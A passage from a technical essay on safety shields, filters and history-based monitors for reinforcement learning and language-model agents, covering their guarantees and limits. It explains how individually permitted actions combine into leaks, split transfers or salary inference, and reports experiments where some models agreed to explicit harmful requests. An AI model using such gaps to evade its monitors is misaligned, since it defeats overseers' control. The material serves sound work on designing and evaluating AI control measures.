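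A penalty for triggering the filter usually helped. With discrete PPO and projection, it reduced the share of corrected actions from 46% to 2% and improved the reward from −0.34 to −0.24. But it brought no gain for SAC and a slight loss for TD3. Penalties were also less helpful in a 15×9 grid world tested by Alshiekh and colleagues, where a robot had to visit two regions while avoiding a moving opponent. The robot learned the optimal path only with a shield that accepted a ranked list of three actions and imposed no penalty.

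The benchmark also gives only mixed support to the advice in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* to credit the reward to the substitute action, which helped with projection but hurt with replacement. With continuous PPO, the trained policy needed a replacement in 86% of steps when training credited the substitute, compared with 23% when it credited the policy's own proposal. PPO assumes that its training data come from the current policy, but random substitutes come from outside it. Krasowski and colleagues therefore recommend crediting the substitute only in algorithms that can learn from actions the current policy did not choose.

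### Faster and slower learning

A filter can speed up learning by removing useless exploration. Without one, most early training episodes may end in an accident before the system earns any reward. In one of Carr and colleagues' tasks, a robot had to cross a grid with obstacles without knowing exactly where it was. Choosing actions at random, it crashed after about 12 steps on average. With a shield it couldn't crash, and random actions brought it to the goal after about 47 steps, so it found the reward far more often from the start.

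Shields mostly sped up learning in Alshiekh and colleagues' early experiments. A simulated car with a shield learned more quickly to drive around a block, and it never hit a wall, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. In the water tank experiment, the system found the best policy either way, but much sooner with a shield. In Seaquest, the shield did not affect the score.

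*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports two newer demonstrations in which a drone delivers a package on a grid. In the first, a second drone is in the way, and the shield assumes that this drone is trying to cause a collision. Over five runs, the shielded drone never collided and learned the task much faster than the unshielded drone, which eventually achieved a similar reward after many accidents.

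In the second demonstration, the wind has a 5% chance of pushing the drone off course at each step. The shields limit the risk of a crash over the next 20 steps to 0, 0.03 or 0.05. Without a shield, the drone learned to take the shortest route, through a narrow gap between buildings. With a limit of 0.03 or 0.05, it still flew between the buildings but kept slightly further from them, and it learned faster and earned a higher reward than the unshielded drone. With a limit of 0, it had to fly all the way around, and its final reward was lower. Stricter limits led to fewer crashes in training.

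A filter might also slow learning by preventing failures that the system could learn from. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* argues that visits to unsafe states can help a system generalise, and Krasowski and colleagues add that an unfiltered system may learn more about how its environment works. This is plausible, but the experiments provide little evidence for it. The zero-risk shield lowered the drone's reward by closing the shorter route, and that loss would remain even if the drone learned perfectly.

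The same is true of Refuel, another of Carr and colleagues' tasks, in which a rover must reach a goal without running out of energy. When episodes lasted only 13 steps, the unshielded rover did better because it risked running out of energy on the way to the goal. The shielded rover had to go back and recharge, so it never arrived in time. The shielded rover's disadvantage disappeared in longer episodes.

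An experiment to measure the effect of hidden failures would need a task in which the filter is exact and permits the best policy, so that any remaining loss comes from learning. Seaquest may come closest to this, and it showed no loss. The evidence for a speed-up is therefore stronger than the evidence for a slowdown, at least in tasks with frequent accidents and rare rewards. A shield helps less in tasks with few accidents. In Evade, where a robot must reach an exit without being caught, Carr and colleagues' shield increased the success rate of random actions from about 1% to 8%, but the trained system improved only marginally.

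Carr and colleagues also tried removing the shield after 1,000 training episodes. When they phased it out gradually, the system performed almost as well as with a permanent shield. Phasing it out could be useful if the shield is mainly there to speed up learning, but the guarantee ends when the shield is removed.

### How large the model can be

Alshiekh and colleagues computed each of their grid-world, car and water-tank shields in about 2 seconds or less. The models were small because they left out almost everything irrelevant to safety. For example, the only input to the car's shield was which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall.

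According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, current methods can handle billions of states, though real applications may need far more. Ten variables with ten possible values each give 10 billion combinations, and each additional such variable multiplies that number by ten.

Continuous systems have similar limits. Krasowski and colleagues report that Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, a standard way to compute safe sets, becomes infeasible with more than four state variables. For their quadrotor they used a method that scales better, but rewriting the safe set as a list of inequalities would take too much computation for much larger systems. Few of the 47 papers they reviewed on provably safe reinforcement learning dealt with complex nonlinear systems or real-world applications.

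The filter also has to be fast enough to keep up with the running system. Masking normally takes longer as the number of actions grows, while replacing an unsafe action with a failsafe needs only one check, however many actions there are.

A shield can also work without a complete model if it can try actions in a simulator. Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021), in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, wrote 42 safety rules for 31 video games and tested six trained systems. Every system broke 24 of the rules, including some that require no planning, such as not walking out of bounds. They then added a shield that uses the game emulator to try every sequence of actions from the current state, up to a fixed length, and blocks actions that could lead to a violation.

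With this shield, all six systems obeyed the rules that require little foresight, but the shield ensured compliance with only some of the difficult rules. The computation needed grows quickly as the shield looks further ahead. With four actions per step, there are about a million sequences of ten steps and about a trillion of twenty. Giacobbe and colleagues also had an emulator that reproduced the game exactly, whereas an office assistant has no emulator of its clients and suppliers.

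## Why permitted outputs can add up to a forbidden result

If a filter meets all the conditions for its guarantee, the system never takes an action outside the permitted set, but it can still cause harm through a combination of permitted actions. A short counting argument shows why this is possible when the filter keeps no record of earlier actions.

### One permitted set for every step

Suppose the office assistant has ten actions. One is reading a client's confidential contract, and another is sending a message to a different client. The company wants to stop the assistant from doing the first and then the second. If the permitted set K is the same at every step, the filter allows every sequence built from K:

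Kⁿ = {(a₁, …, aₙ) : aᵢ ∈ K for every i}.

With all ten actions in K, there are 10 × 10 = 100 sequences of two steps, and only "read, then send" is forbidden. To exclude it, the filter has to drop "read" or "send" from K. Dropping "send" leaves nine actions and 9 × 9 = 81 sequences, so the filter removes 19 sequences to stop one. The other 18 include sending two messages without reading anything, and sending a message before opening the contract.

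There are 100,000 possible five-step sequences, and 8,146 of them contain a "read" followed at some point by a "send". Forbidding "send" removes 40,951 sequences, about four in five of which are harmless.

A better choice of K can't solve this. Suppose the filter never blocks anything harmless. "Read, then wait" is harmless, so "read" must be in K. "Wait, then send" is harmless too, so "send" must also be in K. But then the filter allows "read, then send". Any filter of this kind therefore either lets the forbidden sequence through or blocks something harmless.

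Giving the filter a different permitted set for each step doesn't help much. The same reasoning puts "read" in the first set and "send" in the second, so "read" followed by "send" is still permitted. Forbidding "send" only at the second step removes 10 sequences instead of 19, but nine of those 10 are harmless.

The argument applies to any mask, projection or classifier that checks each output separately. A large enough network can approximate any behaviour inside the permitted set, so only the policy determines whether the assistant ever reads the contract and then sends the message.

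### What the state has to record

A filter whose permitted set K(s) changes with the state can do better, but only if the state records the information the rule depends on. Suppose the state consists of the current task, the account balance and the list of files the assistant can open. Reading the contract changes none of these, so K(s) is the same before and after, and the counting argument applies again. If an engineer adds a list of the confidential files the assistant has read, K(s) can drop "send" once the contract is on that list, and the filter then removes exactly one of the 100 sequences.

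The filter generally permits the same outputs after any two histories that end in the same state. It can be exact only if the specification also allows the same continuations after both.

Physical systems often meet this condition without extra work. A drone's position and speed already reflect all its earlier thrusts, and together they determine whether it can still avoid a wall. In office software, the effects of an action can fall outside the recorded state. After the assistant reads the contract, the contract's text is part of the language model's input, and after it sends the message, the message is in a client's inbox. The policy can then use information from earlier steps that the filter does not have.

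A state can lose information even if every action changes it. If the assistant makes fifty €100 transfers and a client pays in €5,000 the same afternoon, the balance ends up where it started. A filter that uses only the balance can't distinguish that afternoon from one when the assistant paid nobody.

### Order and accumulation

Permitted actions can combine into harm through their order, their total, what a reader can infer from them, or the capabilities they bring together. The harm in "read, then send" depends on order, since the same two actions are harmless in reverse. A tally at the end of the run is the same for both orders, so the filter needs a record of whether the assistant has already read the contract when it tries to send. Order also matters when the manager must approve a payment before the assistant makes it.

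When harm accumulates, the sequence of outputs doesn't matter. If the company limits each transfer to €100, the assistant can pay out €5,000 in 50 transfers without breaking the limit. If the transfers are identical and the state is the same each time, a filter that permits the first must also permit the fiftieth. The probabilistic shield had the same weakness when it permitted one risky order after another.

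In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave a language-model agent a calendar task in which the user had consented to a limited total amount of disclosure. Every action passed its own check, yet with an agent based on Qwen3-30B, the disclosures together exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that compared each action with the declared purpose made no measurable difference, with 20 violations in 60 runs. A guard that kept a running total prevented all the violations and blocked nothing in 120 harmless control runs.

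A second model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit, even without a guard. The per-action check allowed both models to cause the harm, but only one did. This was one small, artificial task, so the 37% violation rate is weak evidence about agents in general.

### Inference from permitted answers

Sometimes a user can work out the forbidden result from permitted outputs, even though none of them contains it. Suppose the company keeps individual salaries confidential but lets the assistant report total pay for any group of at least five people. A department has seven men and one woman. Someone asks for the department's total pay, which is €412,000, and then for the men's total pay, which is €361,000. Both groups are large enough, so the filter permits both answers. The difference, €51,000, is the woman's salary.

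*Diffix*, a paper on anonymising databases, uses the same example for a computer science department. InformIT's *Computer Security and Statistical Databases* describes a variant in which someone knows about a change in staff. If salaries total €412,000 in May and €460,000 in June, and the only change is one new employee, that person earns €48,000. The question is the same both times, so no rule about which questions are acceptable could allow it in May and block it in June.

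The company might forbid any two answers about groups that differ by one person, but this rule requires a record of earlier answers and still doesn't keep individual salaries secret. Someone could ask for six salary totals from a team of six, each leaving out a different member. The rule permits this because any two of these groups differ by two people, since each contains someone the other leaves out. Each salary appears in five of the six totals, so adding up the totals and dividing by five gives the pay of the whole team. Subtracting each total from that figure gives the salary of the member left out.

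One defence works even when applied to each answer separately. *Diffix* reports that researchers showed in 1979 how to infer a lot about individuals from exact answers, even when a database refuses questions about small groups, and that unpredictable rounding can prevent this. If the assistant randomly rounds each total up or down to a multiple of €10,000, the department's €412,000 becomes €410,000 or €420,000, and the men's €361,000 becomes €360,000 or €370,000. The difference could then be €40,000, €50,000 or €60,000.

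Rounding makes every answer less accurate, including answers to people who want only the total. Someone can also undo it by asking the same question many times and averaging the answers. If the assistant rounds €412,000 down 80% of the time and up 20% of the time, the average approaches €412,000. Always rounding the same question the same way would stop this, but someone could still get further estimates by adding up the totals for smaller teams.

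### Secure parts and insecure wholes

Components that are safe on their own can also cause harm when connected. *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988) examined this problem for systems that handle secret information. *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996), a report that McCullough co-wrote, gives a worked example with two systems, A and B. In that report, a system counts as secure if its public outputs never let an observer rule out any series of secret inputs.

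System A receives and sends secret signals. It then publicly announces "stop", followed by "odd" or "even" according to the total number of secret signals it has received and sent. This is secure because after any secret input the system may send one more secret signal, which switches the total between odd and even. An observer who hears "even" therefore can't rule out any series of secret inputs. System B works the same way, except that it receives "stop" from outside instead of announcing it.

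When the two systems are connected, each receives the other's secret signals, and A's "stop" goes to B. Both count every signal they exchange. If they exchange three signals and nothing else arrives, both announce "odd". But if one secret signal also reaches A from outside, A counts four and announces "even", while B still announces "odd". The disagreement reveals that a secret input has arrived, which neither system would have revealed alone.

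Brackin and colleagues avoid the problem with a stricter requirement called restrictiveness. It requires, among other things, that a secret input not change how a system responds to a public input that comes immediately afterwards. System B fails this requirement because a secret signal just before "stop" changes its announcement and leaves no time for another signal to hide the change. Brackin and colleagues prove that connecting restrictive systems always produces a restrictive system.

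The way the systems are connected matters too. Noninterference, a related property, requires that secret inputs have no effect on what an observer of public information can see. *The composability of non-interference* (Zakinthinos and Lee, 1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that connected systems keep this property if there is no feedback between them. It also gave a method for connecting systems with feedback that preserves the property. Separate checks can therefore guarantee a secure whole, but they have to cover more than whether each part is secure in isolation.

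### Capabilities that are harmless apart

A language-model agent can gain new abilities through skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that users install. Suppose the office assistant has one skill that reads local files and another that contacts websites. Neither skill can leak a file on its own, but an assistant with both can read a file and send its contents to a website.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) models such cases with rules under which some capabilities together produce another. The closure of a set A is A plus everything produced by applying the rules repeatedly until nothing new appears. A is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capability. Let u₁ be reading files, u₂ contacting websites and f leaking a file, where f is forbidden and the only rule is that u₁ and u₂ together produce f. The rule adds nothing to {u₁} or {u₂} alone, so both sets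 are safe. But the closure of {u₁, u₂} contains f, so the union of two safe sets can be unsafe.

This can happen only because the rule needs both capabilities at once. If each capability followed from a single earlier one, anything reachable from the combined set would already be reachable from one of its parts. Spera found that 42.6% of 900 task records from two public benchmarks included a step that needed several capabilities together, though most of these steps may be harmless.

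Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied this effect for decades. The framework adds a practical way to check combinations. A minimal unsafe set is an unsafe set of capabilities that becomes safe if we remove any one of them. A combination of agents is unsafe exactly when their pooled capabilities contain a minimal unsafe set, so a company could list these sets once and check every new combination against the list.

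The list of minimal unsafe sets can be very long. If a leak needs ten ingredients, and each can come from either of two skills, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such sets. To check whether a single set is minimal and unsafe, a program can compute the closure of the whole set and then the closure with each member left out. Each of these computations is fast by Spera's own analysis, so Spera's claim that the check is coNP-complete, which would make it impractical for large systems, appears to be a mistake.

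A list of capabilities also doesn't show how one skill affects another. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) therefore treats the path through several skills in a particular task as the unit of risk. For example, one skill might rate suppliers and another might pay them. Even if both work as intended, the assistant might treat a good rating, which was only meant as advice, as permission to pay.

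### How often safe skills make a risky pair

Spera's theorem shows that safe components can form an unsafe combination, but not how often they do. In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured the frequency with a framework called SkillReact. They downloaded 1,520 skills from ClawHub, a public registry, and searched the text and code of each for signs of eight capabilities, such as reading files or sending data over a network. They also defined ten forbidden patterns, each a combination of two or three capabilities.

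Of the 1,520 skills, 869 matched a forbidden pattern on their own. The other 651 were individually safe by that test. They form 211,575 pairs, and 47,075 of these (22.25%) matched a forbidden pattern when Wang and colleagues combined the capabilities of both skills. In 72% of these matching pairs, the combined capabilities included reading files and sending data out.

The 22.25% figure greatly overestimates the real risk because the search was crude. For example, it could match the phrase "no API keys needed" as a sign that a skill uses credentials. Wang and colleagues therefore sampled 200 hits, 20 for each pattern, where a hit is one pair matched with one pattern. Two language models assessed each hit, and a human auditor made the final decision. When the results were weighted by how common each pattern was, about 18% of hits were real risks (95% confidence interval 11% to 27%). For the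 most common pattern, reading files and sending data out, the auditor judged only 2 of the 20 sampled hits to be real risks.

The share of risky pairs is lower than 18%, because most pairs had no hits. The search produced 78,878 hits, so about 14,400 should be real. Each risky pair has at least one real hit, so at most about 14,400 pairs, or 6.8% of the total, are risky. If all the hits for the same pair are either real or false together, the estimate is about 4%. At that rate, someone who installed ten of the individually safe skills at random would have 45 pairs, of which nearly two would be risky on average.

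These estimates depend on a single auditor, who saw the models' verdicts first and never overruled them when the models agreed. Wang and colleagues also looked only at pairs of skills, so they would have missed a combination that needs three.

A risky pair of skills gives the agent the means to do harm, but the host model, the language model that runs the skills, still has to use them. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues openly asked three Claude models for a harmful series of actions, testing each model three times on each of three risky pairs. Haiku 4.5 issued the whole series in all nine runs. Opus 4.7 issued only the first part in eight runs and refused once, while Sonnet 4.6 refused every time.

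The researchers then made the same request to six models from other developers and changed only which skills were installed. The models agreed in 17 of 18 runs with no skills, 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair and 11 of 18 with the risky pair. The researchers assessed the models' written replies, not actions. They concluded that the skills determine what an agent can do, and that whether the risk leads to harm depends on the host model's disposition.

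The request was explicit, so the experiment measured whether models would agree to something openly harmful. It doesn't show how often an agent would combine two skills harmfully when each step looks routine. *AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 2,653 harmful tasks divided into harmless-looking steps. Success rates ranged from about 20% to 83%, depending on the model and the software around it.

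### Would a stricter filter be enough?

A company could prevent harmful combinations by restricting each output more tightly. Suppose it wants to limit transfers to €1,000 a day, and the payment program accepts at most 50 transfers a day. A limit of €20 per transfer keeps the daily total within €1,000, even if the filter has no record of earlier transfers. But it also blocks payment of a single €100 invoice, and if the number of transfers were unlimited, no per-transfer limit above zero would guarantee the daily total.

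Forbidding another action makes sense when the company hardly needs it. An assistant that never has to contact clients can lose "send" with almost no effect on its work. Skills would be affected much more. SkillReact searched the 1,520 skills and found signs of outbound network access in 70.5% of them, so a ban on it would block most of the registry.

The company could also treat a whole sequence as one action. With ten actions and five steps, the policy would choose from 100,000 sequences, and a mask could remove exactly the 8,146 in which the assistant reads the contract and later sends the message. With ten steps, there would be 10 billion sequences.

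An assistant that commits to five steps in advance also can't read an invoice and then decide how much to pay. It could choose a plan with branches instead, but if each step has just two possible results, a five-step plan must specify an action for 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 situations. With ten actions to choose from, there are 10³¹ such plans. The assistant could still read the contract in the last step of one sequence and send the message in the first step of the next. To prevent this, the filter would need a record of the previous sequence, so it would no longer be a per-output filter.

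A filter needs a record of the earlier steps to block only the step that completes the harm. Without a record of the "read", it has to block every "send". In the transfer example, the payment that exceeds the acceptable total may look exactly like the first one. In the salary example, either total is harmless alone, so the filter would have to block whichever came second, and the actual last step is a subtraction that someone does outside the system.

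Checking every combination before the system runs is possible for small models, and a shield does something similar when it computes the winning region, but in general it may be impossible. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) showed that no algorithm can decide in general whether a user of a computer system could ever acquire a particular right, such as permission to read a certain file, although an algorithm can decide this in restricted cases. Spera's capability sets are a restricted case, because the list of capabilities is fixed and the system never loses one. An agent that can create accounts, write scripts and change permissions may be closer to the general case.

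Most combinations are harmless, including 99 of the 100 two-step sequences, about 92% of the five-step sequences and, by Wang and colleagues' estimates, more than 93% of the pairs of individually safe skills. A system that picked its actions at random might therefore rarely do harm. But a policy does not pick at random, and it may produce a harmful sequence repeatedly if training rewarded the result or if someone steers the assistant towards it. The rarer harmful combinations are, the more harmless sequences a per-output filter has to block for every harmful one it stops.

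## Which sequences a monitor with memory can exclude

A history-based monitor is a filter that allows or blocks each output based on a record of earlier outputs. It can let the office assistant read a client's contract and send messages to other clients, but block those messages once the assistant has read the contract. In 2000, Schneider worked out a limit on the rules such a monitor can enforce.

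### Three premises

Schneider's monitors halt a program when its next step would break a rule. A rule can be any condition on the set of runs the program might produce, but three facts about monitors limit which rules they can enforce.

A monitor can't compare the current run with others, so it can enforce only rules that each run obeys or breaks by itself. It can't enforce a ban on secret inputs influencing public messages, because a single run doesn't show what the messages would have been with a different secret.

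A monitor also has no information about the future. Suppose a rule forbids the trace "pay" but allows "pay, confirm". The monitor has to block the payment because the program might stop right after paying, but this also prevents the permitted trace. A monitor can therefore enforce a rule exactly only if every continuation of a finite trace that breaks the rule also breaks it.

Finally, a monitor has to act at some point, so it must reject a forbidden run after finitely many steps.

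It follows that every forbidden run must begin with a bad prefix, a finite stretch that breaks the rule however the run continues. A rule whose every violation contains a bad prefix is a safety property. In symbols, if P is the set of allowed runs and σ is a run outside P, there must be a number of steps i such that

(the first i steps of σ, followed by τ) ∉ P for every continuation τ.

Schneider concluded that monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties. The same limit applies to a monitor that blocks a step and lets the program try another instead of halting it.

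If a rule is not a safety property, a monitor can still enforce a stricter rule that is one. For example, forbidding all payments guarantees that no payment goes unconfirmed, but it also stops every legitimate payment. Monitors for different safety properties can watch the same run, and if each can halt it, together they enforce all the properties. A company can therefore write one small monitor per rule.

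### A monitor with two states

Schneider describes monitors as automata, and his first example prevents a program from sending a message after it has read a file. The automaton has two states, "no file read" and "file read". It starts in the first state, where it accepts every step, and moves to the second when the program reads a file. In the second state it accepts every step except sending, and it never returns to the first.

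The automaton accepts the trace "send, read, wait". It stays in "no file read" when the program sends the message, moves to "file read" when the program reads the file, and accepts the wait in that state. In the trace "read, wait, send", the read moves the automaton to "file read", and it stays there during the wait. It has no transition for "send" from that state, so the monitor stops the program before the message goes out.

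A monitor can use one bit of memory to record whether a "read" has occurred, then block any later "send" while permitting all other sequences. A filter without memory can prevent a "read" followed by a "send" only by forbidding one of the two actions altogether.

The monitor excludes exactly the sequences the rule forbids, whether or not they are harmful. Once the assistant reads one contract, it can never send another message, even a birthday greeting to a colleague. The company could instead use a separate flag for each client's files and block only messages to other clients. That takes more memory, and the monitor must also identify whose file the assistant has read and who will receive the message.

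### Counters and privacy budgets

When harm accumulates, the monitor needs a counter instead of a flag. To enforce a limit of €1,000 a day, it stores the amount spent so far and permits a transfer of v euros only if

spent + v ≤ 1,000.

If every transfer is €100, the monitor allows the tenth and blocks the eleventh, although the two look identical, because it keeps a running total. The guard that prevented every violation in Pandey and colleagues' calendar task also kept one.

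*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that may transfer only a certain amount to each recipient per day. The monitor keeps a separate counter for each recipient and day, using a trusted clock to determine the day. Each new day gets new counters, so nothing has to reset them at midnight. But a limit per recipient doesn't limit the total. With a cap of €1,000 each, the assistant could still send €20,000 in one day by paying 20 recipients, so limiting the total requires another counter for all transfers together.

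Inference looks harder to exclude because someone can combine permitted answers in so many ways, as with the salary totals. Differential privacy, a mathematical standard for releasing statistics, treats the problem as one of privacy loss that accumulates across answers.

The assistant adds random noise to each answer. An answer has privacy level ε if, for any two databases that differ only in one person's data, and for any possible answer y,

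probability of y with the first database ≤ e^ε × probability of y with the second.

With ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.105. Changing the woman's salary can therefore make any particular answer at most 10.5% more likely.

If the noise in different answers is independent, the probability of a series of answers is the product of the individual probabilities. The factors by which these probabilities can differ between two databases also multiply, so the levels in their exponents add up. *Composition Basics* proves basic composition this way. *Composition of Differential Privacy* (2022) states that the combined level of several answers is at most the sum of their levels, which is kε for k answers at level ε. The rule also holds if someone chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers, because each factor compares the two databases given the same earlier answers.

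The company can therefore set a privacy budget of, say, 1 and have the monitor add up the levels. At 0.1 per answer, it permits ten answers and refuses the eleventh. The factor for all ten is at most e¹, or about 2.72. Suppose someone thinks the woman is equally likely to earn €51,000 or €45,000. After ten answers, the odds can be at most 2.72 to 1, a probability of 73%, whereas two exact answers were enough for certainty.

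The bound covers all dangerous combinations, so the monitor doesn't need a list of them. It also holds when someone asks the same question repeatedly and averages the answers, because each repetition uses more of the budget.

Adding noise makes the answer less accurate. If no salary exceeds €100,000, a standard method adds noise with an average size of €100,000/ε to a pay total. At ε = 0.1 that is €1 million, which makes the answer useless for a department whose total pay is €412,000 but is an error of only 0.05% for a corporation with a €2 billion payroll.

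The monitor also has to keep one budget for the data, not a separate budget for each person or conversation. If two people each have a budget of 1 and compare their answers, the combined level can reach 2. Similarly, a daily transfer limit fails if the counter resets to zero whenever someone restarts the assistant.

### Harm by omission

Harm can also come from inaction. The assistant might never pay an invoice or pass on a client's complaint. A rule that it must eventually do so is a liveness property, meaning that every finite trace can be continued in a way that satisfies the rule. Even if the assistant has ignored the complaint for a year, it could still forward it tomorrow, so there is no bad prefix to trigger the monitor.

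Schneider illustrates the gap with a seller who must serve customers who have paid. After a customer pays, his automaton permits no step except serving that customer, but the seller can still stop without doing so. An assistant that does nothing would also pass any monitor of this kind. Dantas and colleagues similarly observe that, for language-model agents, systems that block unsafe actions do not automatically ensure that the task gets done safely.

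A deadline seems to solve the problem because it turns an obligation into a safety property. *Event Systems and Access Control* interprets obligations as liveness properties but notes that a time limit, such as payment before the end of the month, may be more natural. Any trace in which the month ends without a payment is then a bad prefix.

But the monitor can't prevent that bad prefix, because it can't stop the month from ending. This is why Schneider's monitors can't enforce every safety property, even though he proved that every rule they can enforce is one. His example is a rule that nobody may wait for a resource longer than a fixed number of seconds. Halting the program doesn't stop the clock, and it makes the wait longer. If the rule counts the program's steps instead of seconds, halting prevents the violation, though the person waiting still doesn't get the resource.

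In theory, a monitor can also run out of memory. A rule might require a variable to equal the sum of all its earlier values, and storing that sum can take unlimited space. Schneider doubted this would matter in practice, because real security rules seem to need little memory.

Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), made the problem with clocks precise by dividing actions into those a monitor can control and those it can only observe. They compare two rules that both involve a delay of three time units:

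| Rule | Trace that breaks it | Last action | Can the monitor enforce the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No login for at least three time units after a failure | failure, tick, login | login, which the monitor can block | yes |
| Delivery within three time units of a request | request, tick, tick, tick, tick | tick, which it can only observe | no |

A monitor can enforce a rule exactly when three conditions hold. Every violation must contain a bad prefix that ends in a controllable action. A program must be able to decide whether a finite trace can be extended into an allowed one. And the empty trace must be allowed, because the monitor can't prevent a violation that exists before the system acts.

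For office software, this makes it important to list what the monitor controls. It may control the assistant's transfers but only observe a supplier's direct debits. It can then block transfers that would overdraw the account, but it can't ensure the account is never overdrawn unless it also keeps enough money in reserve. Working out the reserve requires a model of what suppliers can do, and a shield uses the same kind of model to compute its winning region.

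A monitor can also deal with omissions by acting itself. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024) uses enforcers that can suppress some actions and cause others. If the assistant hasn't paid an invoice by an hour before the deadline, such an enforcer could pay it. This works well for actions that a simple program can carry out, such as paying a known amount to a known account, but much less well for an obligation to give a client useful advice.

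### Holding actions back

In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker showed that a monitor can also enforce some liveness properties if it can delay actions. They compare truncation automata, which can only accept an action or halt the program, like the monitors described so far, with edit automata, which can suppress actions and insert others.

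To enforce a rule, a monitor must be sound, meaning its output always obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning it preserves every run that already obeys the rule. The strictest version of transparency requires those runs to come out unchanged.

An edit automaton can exactly enforce the rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. This rule is not a safety property, because a sequence that breaks it, "pay", can be extended to one that satisfies it, "pay, confirm". If the assistant produces "pay, wait, wait, confirm", the automaton holds back the first three actions while the assistant continues as if they had happened. When the confirmation arrives, the automaton releases all four in order. If it never arrives, the payment never leaves the company.

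This method works for the rules that Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties. An infinite run obeys such a rule exactly when infinitely many of its finite prefixes obey it. An allowed run therefore keeps reaching points where the run so far obeys the rule, and at each of these points the monitor can release the actions it has held back. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some liveness properties and some rules that are neither. If a program can check whether a finite trace obeys the rule, and the empty trace is allowed, then renewal properties are all the rules that edit automata can enforce in the strictest sense, apart from an unusual corner case.

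Even a sensible rule can fall outside this class. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of resources that a program must close after opening them. The same difficulty arises if each payment needs its own confirmation and the assistant produces

pay 1, pay 2, confirm 1, pay 3, confirm 2, pay 4, confirm 3, …

Every payment is eventually confirmed, but from the first payment on, at least one is always outstanding. The monitor would hold back the whole run forever, waiting for a point when none is outstanding. It could release each payment together with its own confirmation if the company accepted the change of order, but the strict definition of transparency doesn't allow reordering.

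The method also works only if the monitor can pretend that an action has happened. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor can't pretend to send an email, wait for the recipient's reply, and then decide whether to send it. It also can't delay an action whose effect depends on when it happens, or insert an action that needs a secret key it doesn't have. These limits often matter for language-model agents, because many of their actions are meant to get a response from someone else.

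### Actions that nobody can take back

Ray's July 2026 preprint analyses the case in which a monitor cannot hold actions back to release later. A gate checks each action just before it takes effect and can allow, block or replace it. An allowed action cannot be undone. If the gate blocks an action, that action has no outside effect and the run continues.

Ray proves that such a gate can enforce a rule, soundly and transparently, exactly when the rule allows at least one run, is a safety property, and has good prefixes that the gate can recognise. A good prefix is any finite trace that contains no bad prefix. Which prefixes the gate can recognise depends on its memory. In the main theorem, this memory consists of a finite set of states, a few stored values and some counters. The gate may also receive answers to fixed questions, such as whether a message contains personal data. The theorem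 assumes that these answers are correct, which is a large assumption when a language model supplies them.

One direction of the proof is straightforward. The gate keeps track of the trace and blocks an action exactly when that action would complete a bad prefix. It therefore never lets a violation through and never interferes with an allowed run.

The rule about confirmations also illustrates the other direction. When the assistant proposes a payment, the gate must allow it, because a confirmation might follow and transparency means the gate can't block any step of an allowed run. If the assistant then waits, the gate must allow every wait, however many there are, because the confirmation could still come next. If it never comes, the payment has already gone through, and the gate has allowed a forbidden run one step at a time.

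Any rule that is not a safety property forbids some infinite run even though every finite prefix of that run could still be continued into one the rule permits, so a transparent gate has to allow every step of the forbidden run. The gate cannot enforce more rules by making random decisions or replacing actions.

Ray doesn't claim the classical part of this theory as new. For agents, the useful result is that edit automata lose their extra power once an action is irreversible. A company can sometimes get around this by changing the rule. For example, "no payment without an earlier confirmation" is a safety property, and a one-bit flag can enforce it for a single payment. This works if the confirmation is a manager's approval, but not if it is the supplier's receipt, which comes only after payment. The company could also have the bank execute payments only in the evening, so that a monitor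 can still cancel them during the day.

### Checking a rule before using it

A monitor can perfectly enforce a badly written rule. A company might therefore want a program that checks whether its rules could ever block anything, since a rule that can't is probably a mistake.

Ray proves that no program can predict, for every set of rules, whether the monitor will ever block an action if the rules may use two counters that go up and down and can be tested for zero. Two such counters are enough to simulate any computer program, so a rule can be written that blocks an action only if a given program eventually stops, and no algorithm can decide in general whether a program stops. The monitor itself still works, because at each step it only has to update the counters and check the result.

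The check becomes possible if counters only go up, each test compares one counter with a fixed number, and the counters for different recipients don't affect each other. With a cap of €1,000, the program only has to distinguish the values from 0 to 1,000 and "more than 1,000", because a counter that has passed the cap never drops back below it. It also needs to examine only one recipient, since the same rule applies to all. The problem is then in PSPACE, so the memory required grows at most polynomially with the length of the rules, although the time may grow exponentially.

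These restrictions still allow spending caps, quotas and a ban on sending anything after the user withdraws permission. They exclude some ordinary rules, such as "Pay out no more than clients have paid in", which compares two counters. Ray notes that such comparisons can bring back the power of counters that go down.

Basin and colleagues found a similar boundary when they studied whether a program can decide if a monitor could enforce a given rule. A program can decide this if a finite automaton describes the rule, but not in general if the rule involves unlimited nesting, such as a requirement to undo any number of steps in reverse order.

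### Harms that someone has specified

The counting argument against per-output filters is much weaker when the monitor has memory. If the monitor can recognise a bad prefix of a harmful sequence and controls the step that completes that prefix, it can block the step without affecting any allowed run, which is a hard exclusion of the whole sequence. If permitted actions still combine into a harm of this kind, the cause is a missing rule or a missing record, not a limit on what filters can do.

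Missing rules are the harder problem. Schneider warns that his two-state automaton blocks messages after a file read only if its definition of "send" covers every way of sending a message, including some "buried deep within the bowels" of the system. The definition of "read" must be equally complete. An assistant that has read a confidential contract might write the client's price into a calendar that other clients can see. If the rule counts only email as sending, the monitor can record both steps in full and still permit them. Adding calendar entries to the definition allows the same one-bit flag to exclude this leak.

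## Sequence rules for language-model agents

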